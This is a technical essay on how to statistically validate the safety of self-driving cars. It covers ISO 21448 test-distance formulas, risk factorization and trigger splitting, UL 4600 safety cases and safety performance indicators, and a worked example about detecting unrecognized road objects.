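Annex C of ISO 21448 gives a formula for the test distance. It uses the *Poisson distribution*, which describes how many events occur over a given distance if they happen independently, one at a time and at a constant average rate. If a car causes *R* events per kilometre and drives *τ* kilometres, the expected number of events is *Rτ*, and the probability of seeing none is:

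P(no event) = e^(−*Rτ*)

Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, present the formula as a hypothesis test. They start from the assumption that the car is worse than the acceptable rate *A*, and calculate how likely such a car would be to finish the test without an event. A car that is only barely unacceptable has the best chance, which is e^(−*Aτ*). The developers choose a significance level *α*, the highest chance of passing that they will allow an unacceptable car. Setting e^(−*Aτ*) equal to *α* and solving for the distance gives the stopping rule:

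*τ* = −ln(*α*) / *A*

(ISO uses the letter *α* for the confidence level instead, so its version has 1 − *α* inside the logarithm.)

Suppose the acceptable rate is one event per 100 million km and *α* is 0.05. Since −ln(0.05) is about 3, the cars must drive 300 million km without an event. A hundred cars averaging 50 km/h day and night would need almost seven years.

The test is also much stricter than the criterion. A car that causes exactly one event per 100 million km has only a 5 percent chance of passing, and a car twice as safe has a 22 percent chance. For a 90 percent chance of passing, the car must be about 28 times as safe as the criterion requires.

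If an event occurs during the 300 million km test, the car fails. The developers can decide in advance to tolerate one event, but the test distance then rises to about 474 million km, or about 630 million km for two events. They can't plan the 300 million km test and switch to the longer one after an event, because that gives a bad car a second chance to pass by luck. In this example, switching would raise the chance that a barely unacceptable car passes from 5 to about 7.6 percent.

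In the 2019 document, ISO also warned about events early in a test. If the only event comes after 10 million km, the 474 million km test, which allows one event, still has 464 million km left to drive. That is more than a new test that allows no events would require. Developers who have not changed the car can't discard the event and start again from zero to reduce the remaining distance.

A lower confidence level makes the test much shorter. Betschinske and colleagues calculate that 99 percent confidence requires 4.6 times the distance of the standard's own example. They give that example's confidence as 67 percent, though a factor of 4.6 fits 63 percent, the figure in the 2019 document. At 63 percent, the test in the example above would take only 100 million km. But a barely unacceptable car would have a 37 percent chance of passing, so a pass would be weak evidence for releasing a driverless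 car.

Industry practice may not follow the formula. Betschinske and colleagues quote a draft of ISO/TS 5083, a specification for automated driving, which suggests about as much test driving for level 3 systems as for level 2. They note that the usual derivation would give an infeasible distance at higher levels.

### Independent events on representative roads

The stopping rule assumes that each kilometre is an independent trial. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) examines what an assessor can conclude when successive miles may not be independent. Independence is doubtful because one truck that loses its load can put the same objects in front of several test cars. If events always came in groups of three, there would be a third as many groups as events. A fleet with an event rate just above the acceptable limit would then have a 37 percent chance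 of finishing 300 million km without an event, instead of 5 percent.

The roads also have to be representative. A sample plan in the 2019 document divides the test driving by time of day, speed and weather, with 35 percent of it at night and 5 percent in snow. The plan gets the amount of snow right but not necessarily the amount of debris. Test drivers who keep to well-maintained roads will meet too few fallen objects in any weather. If the route is representative, the limit on the total rate holds even if the risk has a heavy tail of rare objects, most of which the cars will not have met.

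### Counting hazardous behavior instead of injuries

Most mistakes hurt nobody, so developers can shorten the test by counting the mistakes themselves. An annex of ISO 21448 shows how to turn an acceptable rate of harm, *A*, into a tolerable rate of hazardous behavior, *R*:

*A* = *R* × P(*E*|*B*) × P(*C*|*E*) × P(*S*|*C*)

The first factor, exposure, is the probability that hazardous behavior (*B*) occurs in circumstances where it can cause harm (*E*). The second is the probability that nobody then controls the situation (*C*), and the third is the probability that the result is severe enough to count (*S*).

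If each of the three factors is 0.1, one hazardous behavior in a thousand leads to harm. A criterion of one injury per 100 million km then allows one hazardous behavior per 100,000 km, and the required test distance falls from 300 million km to 300,000 km. One car averaging 50 km/h around the clock would drive that distance in 250 days.

The conclusion now depends on the three factors. If each is really 0.2, eight times as many hazardous behaviors lead to harm, and passing the 300,000 km test supports only a rate of one injury per 12.5 million km. Betschinske and colleagues note that the calculation includes no confidence levels for the factors.

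The method works best when developers can measure what happens after the mistake. ISO's 2019 example concerns an emergency brake that activates for no reason. Repeated simulations of a following car, using known distributions of the gaps between cars and of drivers' reaction times, gave the share of false activations that end in a collision at each speed.

The factors are harder to estimate for unrecognized objects. How badly a collision hurts people depends on whether the object is plywood or concrete, so estimating the severity factor requires knowing the mix of objects. A driver behind a falsely braking car can often react, but a level 4 car about to hit an object may have nobody on board who can brake. If the controllability factor is therefore close to 1, the required distance rises from 300,000 km to 3 million km.

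Somebody must also notice the hazardous behavior. People usually report injuries, but a car that fails to detect a sheet of foam and drives over it may leave no record of the mistake. If a safety driver sees the foam and brakes, nobody knows whether the car would have braked in time.

*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) discusses a similar problem with a monitor that can override a car's planned maneuver. A safe outcome after an override does not prove that the override was necessary, so analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened without it. These reconstructions depend on a model and may not show whether the override was needed.

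Salako and Muhammad's main result is that logs that record failures without their type can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when assessors try to use the data conservatively. For example, a monitor might make 50,000 decisions, including two false alarms and two missed dangers. A log that records only "four failures" would look the same if all four had been missed dangers. Developers who want to shorten their tests by counting hazardous behavior therefore need detailed records of what the car did and what it should have done.

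### Separating the object from the failure to brake

Another method divides the hazardous behavior itself into two parts. Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues (2020), in *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis*, proposed it for a car that drives at constant speed along a straight, single-lane road where stationary objects sometimes appear. ISO adopted the method in Annex C of ISO 21448. The expected number of collisions is a product:

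collisions per km = objects per km × P(failure to stop | object)

In one example, the target is less than one collision per 100,000 km. A car meets this target if it encounters fewer than one object per 100 km and fails to stop for fewer than one object in a thousand. Either estimate could be wrong, so their error probabilities add up. Two estimates that each have 97.5 percent confidence therefore give a result with 95 percent confidence.

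As the car approaches an object, it gets several distance estimates while it still has room to stop, and it crashes only if all of them are too large. Vaicenavicius and colleagues use the smallest of the individual error probabilities as an upper limit on the probability that this happens. They don't multiply the probabilities because the result would be too low if the same odd feature spoiled every estimate. Their limit suits an object like the plywood wave, which the detector misses in frame after frame.

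The split saves driving when testers place the objects on a test track or reuse the count of objects for the next car, but not by itself. To show with 97.5 percent confidence that the car fails for fewer than one object in a thousand, testers need about 3,700 approaches without a failure. At one object per 100 km, the car would have to drive 370,000 km to meet that many objects. Testing the target of one failure per 100,000 km directly, at 95 percent confidence, takes 300,000 km.

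The trigger can be as broad as "any solid object in the lane", which is especially useful for unknown hazards. People can count such objects from video or road crews' records without knowing in advance what they will be, so the count includes even an object like a plywood wave.

This works only if the count does not depend on the car's own perception. Suppose the car meets one object per 100 km. It never detects 1 percent of these objects, as with the plywood wave, and detects another 0.05 percent too late to stop. The car will then hit an object about every 9,500 km. If developers count objects with the car's own detector, the undetectable ones are missing from both the object count and the failure count. The calculation then gives one collision per 200,000 km, which is too optimistic by a factor of about 21.

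Staged tests can go wrong in almost the same way. If testers count objects correctly but put only cones and mattresses on the track, they will measure the 0.05 percent and miss the 1 percent.

### Ten ways to reduce test driving

The review by Betschinske and colleagues, from the Technical University of Darmstadt and the car supplier Continental, covers these two methods and eight others:

| Approach | How it could save test driving | Main obstacle |
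|---|---|---|
| Factorizing the acceptance criterion | Counts hazardous behavior, which is more frequent than harm | Developers may overlook dependencies between factors |
| Splitting the hazardous behavior | Estimates the trigger and the system's response separately | Probabilities from an earlier system may not apply |
| Redundancy | Allows a looser target for each independent channel | Channels may share a weakness |
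| Lower certainty requirements | Reduces the confidence level or safety margin | Hard to justify, and may look negligent |
| Sequential testing | Allows testing to continue after an event | Users must choose the hypotheses strictly enough |
| Bayesian statistics | Uses knowledge from before the test | No standard way to turn such knowledge into numbers |
| High-yield routes | Concentrates driving on difficult roads | No established conversion to ordinary driving |
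| Extreme value analysis | Extrapolates from near misses to collisions | No criteria for choosing a measure of closeness |
| Virtual field testing | Adapts old recordings to new sensors | No published method for validating the adaptation |
| Scenario-based testing | Tests selected scenarios instead of kilometres | No accepted threshold for sufficient coverage |

The reviewers rated each approach by whether they could quantify its effect, how much it threatened the validity of the result, what was still missing for practical use, and how much knowledge of the system's internals it required. They call the ratings subjective. They conclude that every approach has gaps or other substantial shortcomings, and that none can fully replace field testing.

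This negative finding is more credible because Continental, which funded the work, would benefit from cheaper testing. However, the review's basic example is false activation of an emergency brake. Missed objects are probably a harder case, for the reasons above.

Some of these approaches, such as sequential testing, shorten testing very little. A sequential test checks the evidence as it comes in, so one event does not have to end the test. But to be shorter than the shortest ordinary test at a significance level of 0.01, it would have to fail good cars more than 92 percent of the time.

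Bayesian statistics looks more promising. Developers start with a probability distribution for the car's event rate, called a *prior*, and update it with the test results. With a flat prior, which treats all rates as equally plausible, the required distance in the example is again 300 million km. Jeffreys' prior, another common choice, is also meant to be neutral but puts relatively more weight on low rates. It cuts the distance to about 192 million km, a reduction of more than a third, even though the prior contains no knowledge about the car.

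In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) use conservative Bayesian inference, which lets assessors use prior knowledge while avoiding optimistic biases. They argue that such knowledge could bring substantial advantages if a car's design gives strong reasons to expect safety before road testing. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) similarly concludes that high prior confidence could reduce the necessary testing to a feasible level.

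This is a reasonable way to use engineering evidence, but the prior then has to account for unknown hazards. A developer can be confident about an emergency brake because engineers have checked its logic, but has much less reason to be confident about how a detector responds to objects it has not been tested on.

High-yield routes and extreme value analysis have a related weakness. Developers can choose difficult roads only if they know what makes a road difficult for the car. Near misses help only if someone measures them independently of the car's perception, since a car that does not detect an object will not record nearly hitting it.

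### The part missing from the corrected formula

Putze and colleagues found three errors in ISO's factorization that are not just simplifications made for an example. The first is that its probabilities leave out conditions. The formula uses the probability of severe harm given an uncontrolled situation, but that probability also depends on which hazardous behavior led to the situation. Suppose uncontrolled situations cause severe harm 10 percent of the time on average, but 2 percent of the time after false braking and 50 percent after missed objects. Using the average would understate the risk from missed objects by a factor of five.

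The second error is that the formula considers only one hazardous behavior. In the DLR example of ice sliding off a truck, keeping too short a distance and swerving badly can both lead to a collision with the ice. If developers allow each of three behaviors the whole acceptable rate, the total may be three times that rate.

The third error is treating the factors as independent of the system. A car that prefers highways will follow trucks more often, and so will a car that is allowed to drive only in traffic jams. The same objection applies to the trigger split. Vaicenavicius and colleagues call the number of objects "purely a property of the environment", which is true on their single fixed road, but a real car that follows trucks will probably meet more fallen cargo than one that avoids them.

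Putze and colleagues propose a corrected formula that adds up the risk from every known chain of events:

P(*H*) ≤ Σ P(*T*) × P(*B*|*T*) × P(*V*|*B*,*T*) × P(*H*|*V*,*B*,*T*)

Here *T* is a triggering condition, *B* is a hazardous behavior, *V* is a hazardous event (one in which a hazard occurs in conditions where it can cause harm), and *H* is the harm. Each probability now depends on everything before it in the chain, and the sum covers all combinations.

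This fixes the errors, but it covers only triggers, behaviors and events that developers have identified. Putze and colleagues explicitly assume that harm occurs only through an identified combination of these. For an object like the plywood wave, the assumption is false until somebody identifies the object. A complete limit would need another term for harm from all other causes, which Clause 11 is meant to estimate.

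Suppose the known chains account for 40 percent of an acceptable rate of one injury per 100 million km. The unknown ones may then cause at most 0.6 injuries per 100 million km. To show this at a significance level of 0.05, the cars would have to drive 500 million km without an injury from an unknown cause. Testing the total rate, which includes both parts, takes 300 million km. The corrected formula therefore helps identify which known hazards contribute most to the risk, but it does not reduce the distance needed to test the unknown part.

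Despite its errors, ISO's original factorization has the advantage of starting from the rate of hazardous behavior, whatever triggered it, so a failure to brake for an unforeseen object counts like any other. Developers could combine the two by adding the missing conditions and covering all hazardous behaviors without listing their triggers. They would still need system-specific factors and an observer who notices the objects that the car misses.

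### New software and new routes

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* takes the strict position that test driving supports a reliability claim only for the software version that was tested. Vaicenavicius and colleagues likewise write that a change to most parts of an automated driving system would in principle require repeating the whole road test. If a company updated its detector every month, it would need about 8,300 cars driving around the clock to complete 300 million km for each version.

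This strictness is reasonable because any change to a system can create new unknown hazardous scenarios. In the 2019 document, ISO expected the average distance between unintended behaviors to fall whenever developers added a feature, and to rise again as they fixed the new problems.

Developers can recover some of the earlier evidence by replaying recorded sensor data through the new software. Betschinske and colleagues say this can replace a separate field test for each software change during development, if developers have validated the replay and kept the same hardware. Replay especially suits detectors, because the recording of a plywood wave stays the same whichever network processes it. However, someone still has to label the wave in the recording, or the new detector's miss will also go unnoticed. Moving a camera or changing its resolution can also make the old recordings unrepresentative.

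Statistical methods can also carry over evidence. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) extends conservative Bayesian inference to the failure rates before and after a change. Assessors can then use partial knowledge of how the two rates are related, such as a justified belief that the new version is probably no worse. The same method applies to an unchanged car in a new environment. Tests on known scenarios can support such a belief for known hazards, but they give less reason to think unknown hazards have stayed the same.

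Another option is to look at the trend across software versions. Zhao and colleagues fitted models of software improvement to 51 months of data on how often human drivers had to take over from Waymo's cars. Waymo updated its software during that time, so the data cover several versions. A falling trend is encouraging, but the next update can reverse it, and *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* warns about the risks of basing safety claims on extrapolating such trends.

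Routes raise the same problem. DGITM lists four differences between a new route and the conditions assumed at approval that require another look at events such as crossing an intersection:

- a significantly different density of intersections
- different speeds at intersections
- different types of road user
- obstructions that block the view

The guide recommends basing the original approval on demanding conditions, so that fewer routes need extra work. This is sensible for conditions planners can observe or look up on a map, but a new route past a furniture market could match the old one on all four points and still have ten times as many objects in the road.

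The trigger split would help here because the company could send human-driven cars along the new route to count the objects, then multiply that count by the failure probability it already has. If the objects are the same kinds as before, ten times as many objects mean ten times as many expected collisions. If the market mostly adds glass tabletops, the old failure probability no longer applies, and the company has to measure it again.

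## How UL 4600 argues safety when some hazards are unknown

A robotaxi developer cannot drive 300 million kilometres for every new version of its software, and no analysis can show that its list of hazards is complete. It will therefore be unsure how safe its cars are when it releases them. UL 4600 has the developer argue, with evidence, that the risk is acceptable despite these gaps, and then keep checking the argument against what happens on the road.

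Koopman and Wagner (2020) explain in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* why even a large test program leaves this uncertainty. They imagine 10 billion miles of simulation, built on 100 million miles of recorded road data and checked with 10 million miles of test driving. The recordings would miss many kinds of event that each occur once per 100 million miles, yet together such events can be common.

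Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of odd object, and a car meets each kind once per 100 million miles. The car mishandles every kind until its developers have seen it, and one mishandled encounter in 100 kills somebody. The recordings will contain about 632 of the kinds, and the developers fix how the car handles all of those. The car still meets one of the other 368 kinds about every 272,000 miles, which leads to a death about every 27 million miles. If the goal was one death per 100 million miles, the car's death rate is almost four times too high. The car would still have a 69 percent chance of finishing the 10 million test miles without a death.

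Three times as much recorded data would solve the problem in this example, but developers do not know in advance how many rare objects there are. Koopman and Wagner call this a cyclic dependency, because only large-scale operation can resolve the uncertainty, which is itself a reason not to start operating at that scale.

Koopman and Widen note that ISO 21448 allows for later improvement but is based on the assumption that the developer has already achieved the absence of unreasonable risk at first release. They say UL 4600, by contrast, allows for the possibility that a developer expects the risk to be acceptable but is still substantially unsure of it.

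### Claims, arguments and evidence

In slides about UL 4600, Fratrik and Nneji (2020) explain the three parts of a safety case in plain words. The claims state what "safe" means, the arguments explain why the developers think the vehicle is safe, and the evidence supplies the data. Slides by Koopman (2021) give an example. The claim is that the system avoids pedestrians, and the argument is that it detects them and maneuvers to avoid them. This produces three smaller claims:

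- The system detects pedestrians.
- It maneuvers around the pedestrians it has detected.
- It stops if it cannot maneuver around them.

Each smaller claim needs its own evidence, such as tests, analyses or simulations. Dividing a claim this way shows which part of it lacks support. If the claims covered objects instead of pedestrians, the car that hits the plywood wave would fail only the first claim, because its planner and brakes work. A hundred successful braking tests would support the third claim but not the first.

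The core of the standard is chapters 5 to 17, which cover the content of the safety case. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) explains that these chapters consist of numbered clauses, with *prompt elements* that give more detail about what the case should address. Each prompt element is labelled mandatory, required, highly recommended, recommended or pitfall.

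Fratrik and Nneji call these lists "seeded hazard lists." Companies can use them to learn about hazards that other developers have already found, but the lists can't include a hazard that nobody has encountered or imagined. UL describes the lists as non-exhaustive and expects design teams to extend them. It also describes the standard's requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" for an acceptable safety case.

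The third edition is 291 pages long, but a developer does not have to build a car that copes with every item in it. In Mobility Engineering Tech's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*, Koopman responds to complaints about the standard's length by saying that developers only have to do what matters for their vehicle. Nat Beuse, then head of safety at Uber's self-driving unit, adds that nobody can design a vehicle to UL 4600 and that the standard forces a company to structure its safety argument.

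UL 4600 requires an independent assessor, who can work for the same company. According to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, the assessor mainly audits whether the safety case is complete and traceable. Experts within the development team assess its technical substance. An assessor might therefore confirm that the case contains a claim about unrecognized objects and evidence for it, while the team judges how good that evidence is. Outsiders can't easily check that judgment, because the company does not have to publish its safety case. The assessment report describes how far the case conforms to the standard, but not its contents.

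### How much risk is acceptable

UL 4600 sets no pass/fail level of risk, and its definitions leave that level to whoever writes the safety case. In Koopman and Widen's summary, *safe* means having "acceptable post-mitigation risk at the item level as defined by the safety case", and *acceptable* means "sufficient to achieve the overall item risk as determined in the safety case". The *item* is the vehicle and anything else its safety relies on, such as roadside infrastructure or a cloud-based route planner.

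The two definitions refer to each other, so the developer must supply a number or another criterion from outside them, and could choose a lenient one. The definitions still require the developer to state a level for the whole vehicle, which a hazard-by-hazard analysis does not.

UL 4600 recommends adding up the individual risks (prompt element 6.1.1.3.a). Suppose a developer aims for no more than one injury per 100 million km and dismisses any hazard that causes less than one injury per 10 billion km. A thousand hazards just below that cutoff would together cause about one injury per 10 million km, ten times the target.

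The developer can add up only the risks it has listed, so the sum also needs an allowance for risks from unknown hazards. The developer then needs evidence that those risks stay within the allowance, which the clauses on perception and field measurement cover.

### The clauses on perception and changing surroundings

UL's scope statement covers several sources of unrecognized objects, including operation in unstructured environments, incomplete or misleading sensor data, and biased training data. It also covers changes in object types and behaviors during the vehicle's life, so a safety case written before e-scooters became common would need revision once they appeared on the vehicle's streets.

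The detailed requirements for perception are in chapter 8, where sections 8.3 to 8.5 cover sensing, perception and machine learning. Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein (2021), in *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving*, examined the version that the committee voted on, Underwriters Laboratories' *UL 4600 Voting Version December 2019* (2019). According to its archive entry, the vast majority of that version's content is identical to the first edition.

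Clause 8.4.1 concerns the claim that perception performs acceptably. The developer must support it with at least two measurements and may add others:

- The *false negative* rate shows how often the system misses objects that are there.
- The *false positive* rate shows how often it reports objects that are not there.

Requiring both makes sense because a developer can often improve one by making the other worse. A detector that reports anything faintly resembling an object might detect the plywood wave, but it might also make the car stop for steam. Hoss and colleagues found that the draft does not prescribe how to test perception. UL revised the requirements for sensors and object tracking in the second edition, so the current wording may differ.

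A very low false negative rate does not show whether a perception system can detect stage scenery if the test set contained none. Hoss and colleagues concluded in 2021 that how to test perception in a way that reflects safety was still an open issue. Their review focuses mainly on other road users, not on static obstacles such as the plywood wave.

Clause 5.4.3 addresses this problem more broadly. It covers evidence about aspects of the vehicle that are difficult to reproduce, and one of its prompt elements requires developers to use *safety performance indicators* (SPIs) to support the validity of that evidence. If developers can't recreate every odd object on a test track, they have to measure how the cars respond to such objects in service.

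### Measurements that can refute a claim

The first edition of UL 4600 defined SPIs as performance metrics specifically related to safety. In *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)*, Koopman and Kane (2021) considered this too general because people were tempted to count things like a smooth ride. They proposed a stricter definition, under which an SPI must compare measured values with a threshold, and the result must support or refute a specific claim in the safety case. Ratiu and colleagues quote the same definition from the 2023 edition.

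A safety performance indicator (SPI) has a metric, a threshold and a claim. A camera's false negative rate of 1 percent is only a metric. It becomes an SPI when the developers decide what rate would be too high and which claim would then be false. If the measured rate crosses that threshold, they have an *SPI violation* and must reconsider the claim. A claim can also be false without an SPI violation.

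*Lagging* indicators count events such as crashes and injuries after they happen. *Leading* indicators, such as how often a car unexpectedly falls back on an emergency stop, are meant to predict those events. A note in UL 4600 (16.2.2.6.2) rules out relying on lagging indicators alone. The standard also highly recommends comparing the leading indicators' predictions with the lagging results, so that developers can recalibrate the predictions.

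Koopman's *Safety Performance Indicator (SPI) metrics (Metrics Episode 14)* (2020) describes four types of SPI:

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Behavior of the whole vehicle | Collisions, near misses and traffic violations |
| Failure of planned risk reduction | A hazard that occurs more often than the analysis assumed |
| Surprises | An object that flickers between classifications |
| Recovery from faults | How often a fallback is needed, and how often it works |

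Some of these reveal problems that the car's safety measures hide. If a car has two computers and one crashes every ten minutes, the passengers may notice nothing because the other keeps working. But if the safety case was based on one crash a year, both computers will fail together much sooner than planned. Koopman applies the same reasoning to perception. When three sensors vote on whether an object is there, the car can still behave safely if one is wrong, and the disagreement leaves a record of the error. Developers can use these records to find some false negatives without labelled objects, though not when all three sensors miss the object.

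The rate of surprises is the closest measure of unknown hazards. In another post in the series, Koopman borrows the idea from software engineering, where developers use the rate at which they find new bugs to estimate how many remain. A surprise is a gap in the requirements or something in the environment that the developers did not know about, not an ordinary programming error. If surprises occur every hour in testing, they will probably keep occurring that often after release.

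If no surprise occurs in 100,000 hours of driving, the developers can conclude with 95 percent confidence that surprises occur less than once per 33,000 hours, under the statistical assumptions behind ISO's test distance. At 50 km/h, that is once per 1.7 million km. The figure's reliability depends on how thoroughly the developers look for surprises, and Koopman stresses that somebody has to investigate unexpected behavior even when it seems benign.

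One bad event does not always refute a claim. Koopman and Kane give the example of a budget that allows one incident of a certain type per 100 million km. A fleet that exactly meets this budget has a 39 percent chance of at least one such incident in 50 million km, so one incident in that distance is only weak evidence against the claim. Three would be much stronger evidence, because the chance of three or more is only 1.4 percent. Developers have to set the threshold for rejecting the claim for the fleet as a whole, and data from a single car can't show whether the fleet has crossed it. They should still investigate the first incident, which may reveal a hazard they can fix.

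### An indicator for the plywood wave

Suppose the company again allows one injury per 100 million km and one missed object in a thousand injures somebody, so its cars may miss one object per 100,000 km. If the fleet drives a million kilometres a month, it could use this SPI:

- **Claim:** The cars fail to report a solid object in their path no more than once per 100,000 km.
- **Metric:** Software searches the recordings for lidar points at least 20 cm above the road, in the car's path, where the object list was empty. Reviewers watch the video and discard steam, spray and leaves.
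- **Threshold:** The budget allows an average of 10 missed objects a month. A month with 18 or more is a violation.

A fleet that exactly meets the budget would reach 18 by chance in 1.4 percent of months. If the true rate doubled, the chance of a violation in the first month would be about 70 percent. Waiting for injuries would take far longer, since a fleet of this size that meets the target averages more than eight years between injuries.

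This SPI would count the plywood wave, because the lidar returned points from its surface even though the detector reported nothing. It would miss a pallet 15 cm high or a sagging wire that returns almost no points. It also counts objects only after the cars have failed to report them, so a violation means the cars have probably already hit a number of things. The cars can't avoid this by braking for every unexplained cluster of points, because a cluster may be steam and they can't wait for a reviewer to rule that out.

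The threshold is also abrupt, since a month with 17 missed objects passes and one with 18 fails, although the two are almost equally worrying. *Subjective logic* offers a more gradual alternative because it divides an opinion about a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) applies it to safety arguments for systems in operation.

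A new detector could make SPI counts collected with the old one irrelevant. UL 4600 requires developers to record which configuration produced the SPI data and to consider updating the SPIs whenever they assess the safety impact of a software update.

### Indicators that monitor the indicators

Whether a set of SPIs is good enough is itself a claim that developers have to support. Ratiu and colleagues, from Volkswagen, its software company CARIAD and two German universities, found that the reasoning behind SPIs often stays implicit, so they wrote it out as an argument. Their top claim is that the company uses SPIs to keep its safety case valid throughout the vehicle's life. It depends on three others:

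1. The developers have defined enough SPIs. These must capture every loss and near miss, predict losses early enough for a response, and cover the important parts of the safety case.
2. The company collects violations reliably and analyzes their causes in time.
3. It responds adequately, by revising the safety case, updating the software or restricting operation. A restriction might lower the cars' speed, close certain streets to them or ground the whole fleet.

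Ratiu and colleagues then challenge their own argument in eleven places. One challenge is that no set of SPIs may be sufficient in an open world. Another is that the response may come too late to prevent a loss. They propose eight *meta-SPIs* to detect when such a challenge is justified:

| What happens | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| A loss occurs, but no lower-level SPI was in violation | The SPIs gave no early warning |
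| A high-level SPI fails while the lower-level ones hold | The lower-level SPIs predict too little |
| An SPI fails again before analysts have finished with its last violation | The analysts are overloaded |
| Analysts find no conclusive cause for a violation | The system needs better diagnostics |
| Low-level violations continue and the data offer no explanation | The analysis is missing changes or weak SPIs |
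| An SPI keeps failing after a fix | The fix does not work |
| High-level violations remain surprising after the developers revise the SPIs | The new SPIs predict no better |
| Violations continue after the company restricts operation | The restrictions must be tighter |

Suppose the company had defined SPIs only for missed cars, cyclists and pedestrians. If a car then hit the plywood wave and broke its windscreen, none of those SPIs would be violated, so the first meta-SPI would reveal a gap. The company might then add the lidar indicator described above.

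The first meta-SPI works only after a loss. The second can work earlier if the high-level SPIs include near misses and someone notices them. All eight depend on visible events, so none can reveal an object that the cars keep missing with no recorded consequence. Ratiu and colleagues describe their set as incomplete and have not yet validated it. Their argument is still useful because it breaks "we monitor the fleet" into several claims that can fail separately.

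### Releasing a car before the uncertainty is gone

Koopman and Wagner propose *positive trust balance* to address the cyclic dependency. They contrast it with *positive risk balance*, which means that a self-driving car is safer than a human driver. They accept positive risk balance as a goal but argue that developers can't confirm it with high confidence before release. They say a developer should instead show that the expected risk is acceptable and commit to reducing the uncertainty after release. The argument has four parts.

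The developer first does as much analysis, simulation and testing as is reasonably practicable. If the results are good, the developer has reason to expect acceptable safety, but the error bars still include unacceptable outcomes.

Engineering rigor adds evidence that testing can't provide. Conventional software should follow established standards such as ISO 26262. For machine learning, where good practice is still developing, the developer should at least avoid known mistakes, such as training a detector on its validation data.

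Feedback from operation then reduces uncertainty about how safe the cars are. The developer monitors SPIs, investigates near misses and corrects their causes before they lead to losses. Koopman and Wagner reject the traditional recall model, in which a manufacturer waits for a clear pattern of crashes before acting. They also suggest starting with small pilot fleets, though the developer must expect the cars to be safe enough before running even a pilot.

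The fourth part is a safety culture in which the company takes warnings seriously even when this delays a launch. Koopman and Wagner consider it essential because the argument is easy to abuse. They warn developers not to justify low initial goals by saying that later updates will fix the problems.

Suppose a developer aims for no more than one injury per 100 million km. After testing, the developer is 90 percent sure that the cars will cause 0.5 injuries over that distance, but sees a 10 percent chance that unknown hazards will raise this to 4. The expected rate is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 4 = 0.85, which meets the target.

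A pilot fleet now drives 10 million km. If near misses are 100 times as frequent as injuries, the developer should see about 5 near misses if the cars are good and about 40 if they are bad. These outcomes are easy to tell apart, and even the bad cars would cause only 0.4 injuries on average during the pilot. A modest amount of driving can therefore resolve most of the uncertainty with fairly few injuries, which is a strong argument for the approach.

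Deploying the robotaxis also gathers evidence faster than waiting for more tests. A hundred test cars need almost seven years to drive 300 million km, but 5,000 robotaxis running around the clock need only 50 days. However, a larger fleet can also do harm faster. If the company skipped the pilot and the cars were unsafe, they would injure about 12 people in those 50 days.

The weak point is the 10 percent estimate. If the chance of the bad outcome is really 15 percent, the expected rate rises to 1.025 and the cars no longer meet the target. The release decision therefore depends on how likely the developer thinks serious unknown hazards are, which is what testing reveals least about. A developer under commercial pressure could easily choose 10 percent over 15, and an assessor would find it hard to prove either number wrong.

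Such estimates are supposed to rest on engineering rigor, which may not be enough to support them. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 exchange on a mailing list for safety engineers, one participant recalls an analysis of claims that an aircraft will have less than one accident per billion hours. According to this account, the limited operation before certification added almost nothing to existing confidence in such claims, and the other evidence did not make them plausible either. A target of one injury per 100 million km is less extreme, at about one per 2 million hours at 50 km/h, but aircraft engineers have much more experience with their methods than anyone has with machine learning methods for road perception. Koopman and Wagner themselves list the immaturity of these methods among the main sources of uncertainty.

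The pilot also has the usual weakness of methods based on near misses. Cars do not record near misses with objects they fail to detect, so cars with poor perception might report few near misses and appear safe.

### A safety case for unrecognized objects

A safety case for the robotaxis might contain a branch whose main claim is that the cars fail to report a solid object in their path no more than once per 100,000 km. To support it, suppose the company has added a second detection channel that uses only the shape of the lidar points and does not try to classify the object. The branch could look like this:

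| Claim | Evidence before release | SPI in service |
|---|---|---|
| A. The trained detector reports familiar objects in time to stop | False negative and false positive rates for each kind of object, by light and weather | Objects that only the second channel reports |
| B. The second channel reports solid objects of any kind above 20 cm | Track tests with objects that the developers have not seen | Objects that only the trained detector reports |
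| C. The two channels rarely miss the same object (**weakest evidence**) | Comparison of both channels' misses in recordings that people have labelled | Objects in road crews' reports that neither channel recorded |
| D. The company corrects a rise in misses before it causes unacceptable risk | Records of how quickly it fixed earlier problems | Age of the oldest violation without a completed analysis |

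Under Claim B, the trained detector does not have to flag inputs that are new to it, which Koopman and Widen consider a fundamental difficulty for machine learning. But the company still has to show that the two channels together miss few enough objects.

If the cars meet one object per 100 km, the main claim allows them to miss one object in a thousand. Suppose each channel misses one in 100. If the misses are independent, both channels miss the same object only once in 10,000, a tenth of the allowed rate. If the second channel also misses half of the objects the first one misses, both miss one object in 200, five times the allowed rate. Each channel's own error rate is the same in both cases, so good evidence for A and B does not show whether C is true.

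The two channels probably share some misses because both use the lidar. For example, both could miss an object whose dark, wet surface reflects few laser pulses. A 2019 post on Koopman's blog lists the assumption that perception failures are independent among the mistakes seen in real safety arguments. It says that developers must argue that perception is safe instead of assuming it.

Claim C is also the hardest to check. The car's log records a disagreement when only one channel misses an object, but shows an empty lane when both miss it. People can find these shared misses by labelling recordings, but labelling enough of them is slow. The company needs about 3,000 representative objects without a shared miss to show with 95 percent confidence that the channels share fewer than one miss per thousand objects. At one object per 100 km, that means labelling 300,000 km of driving.

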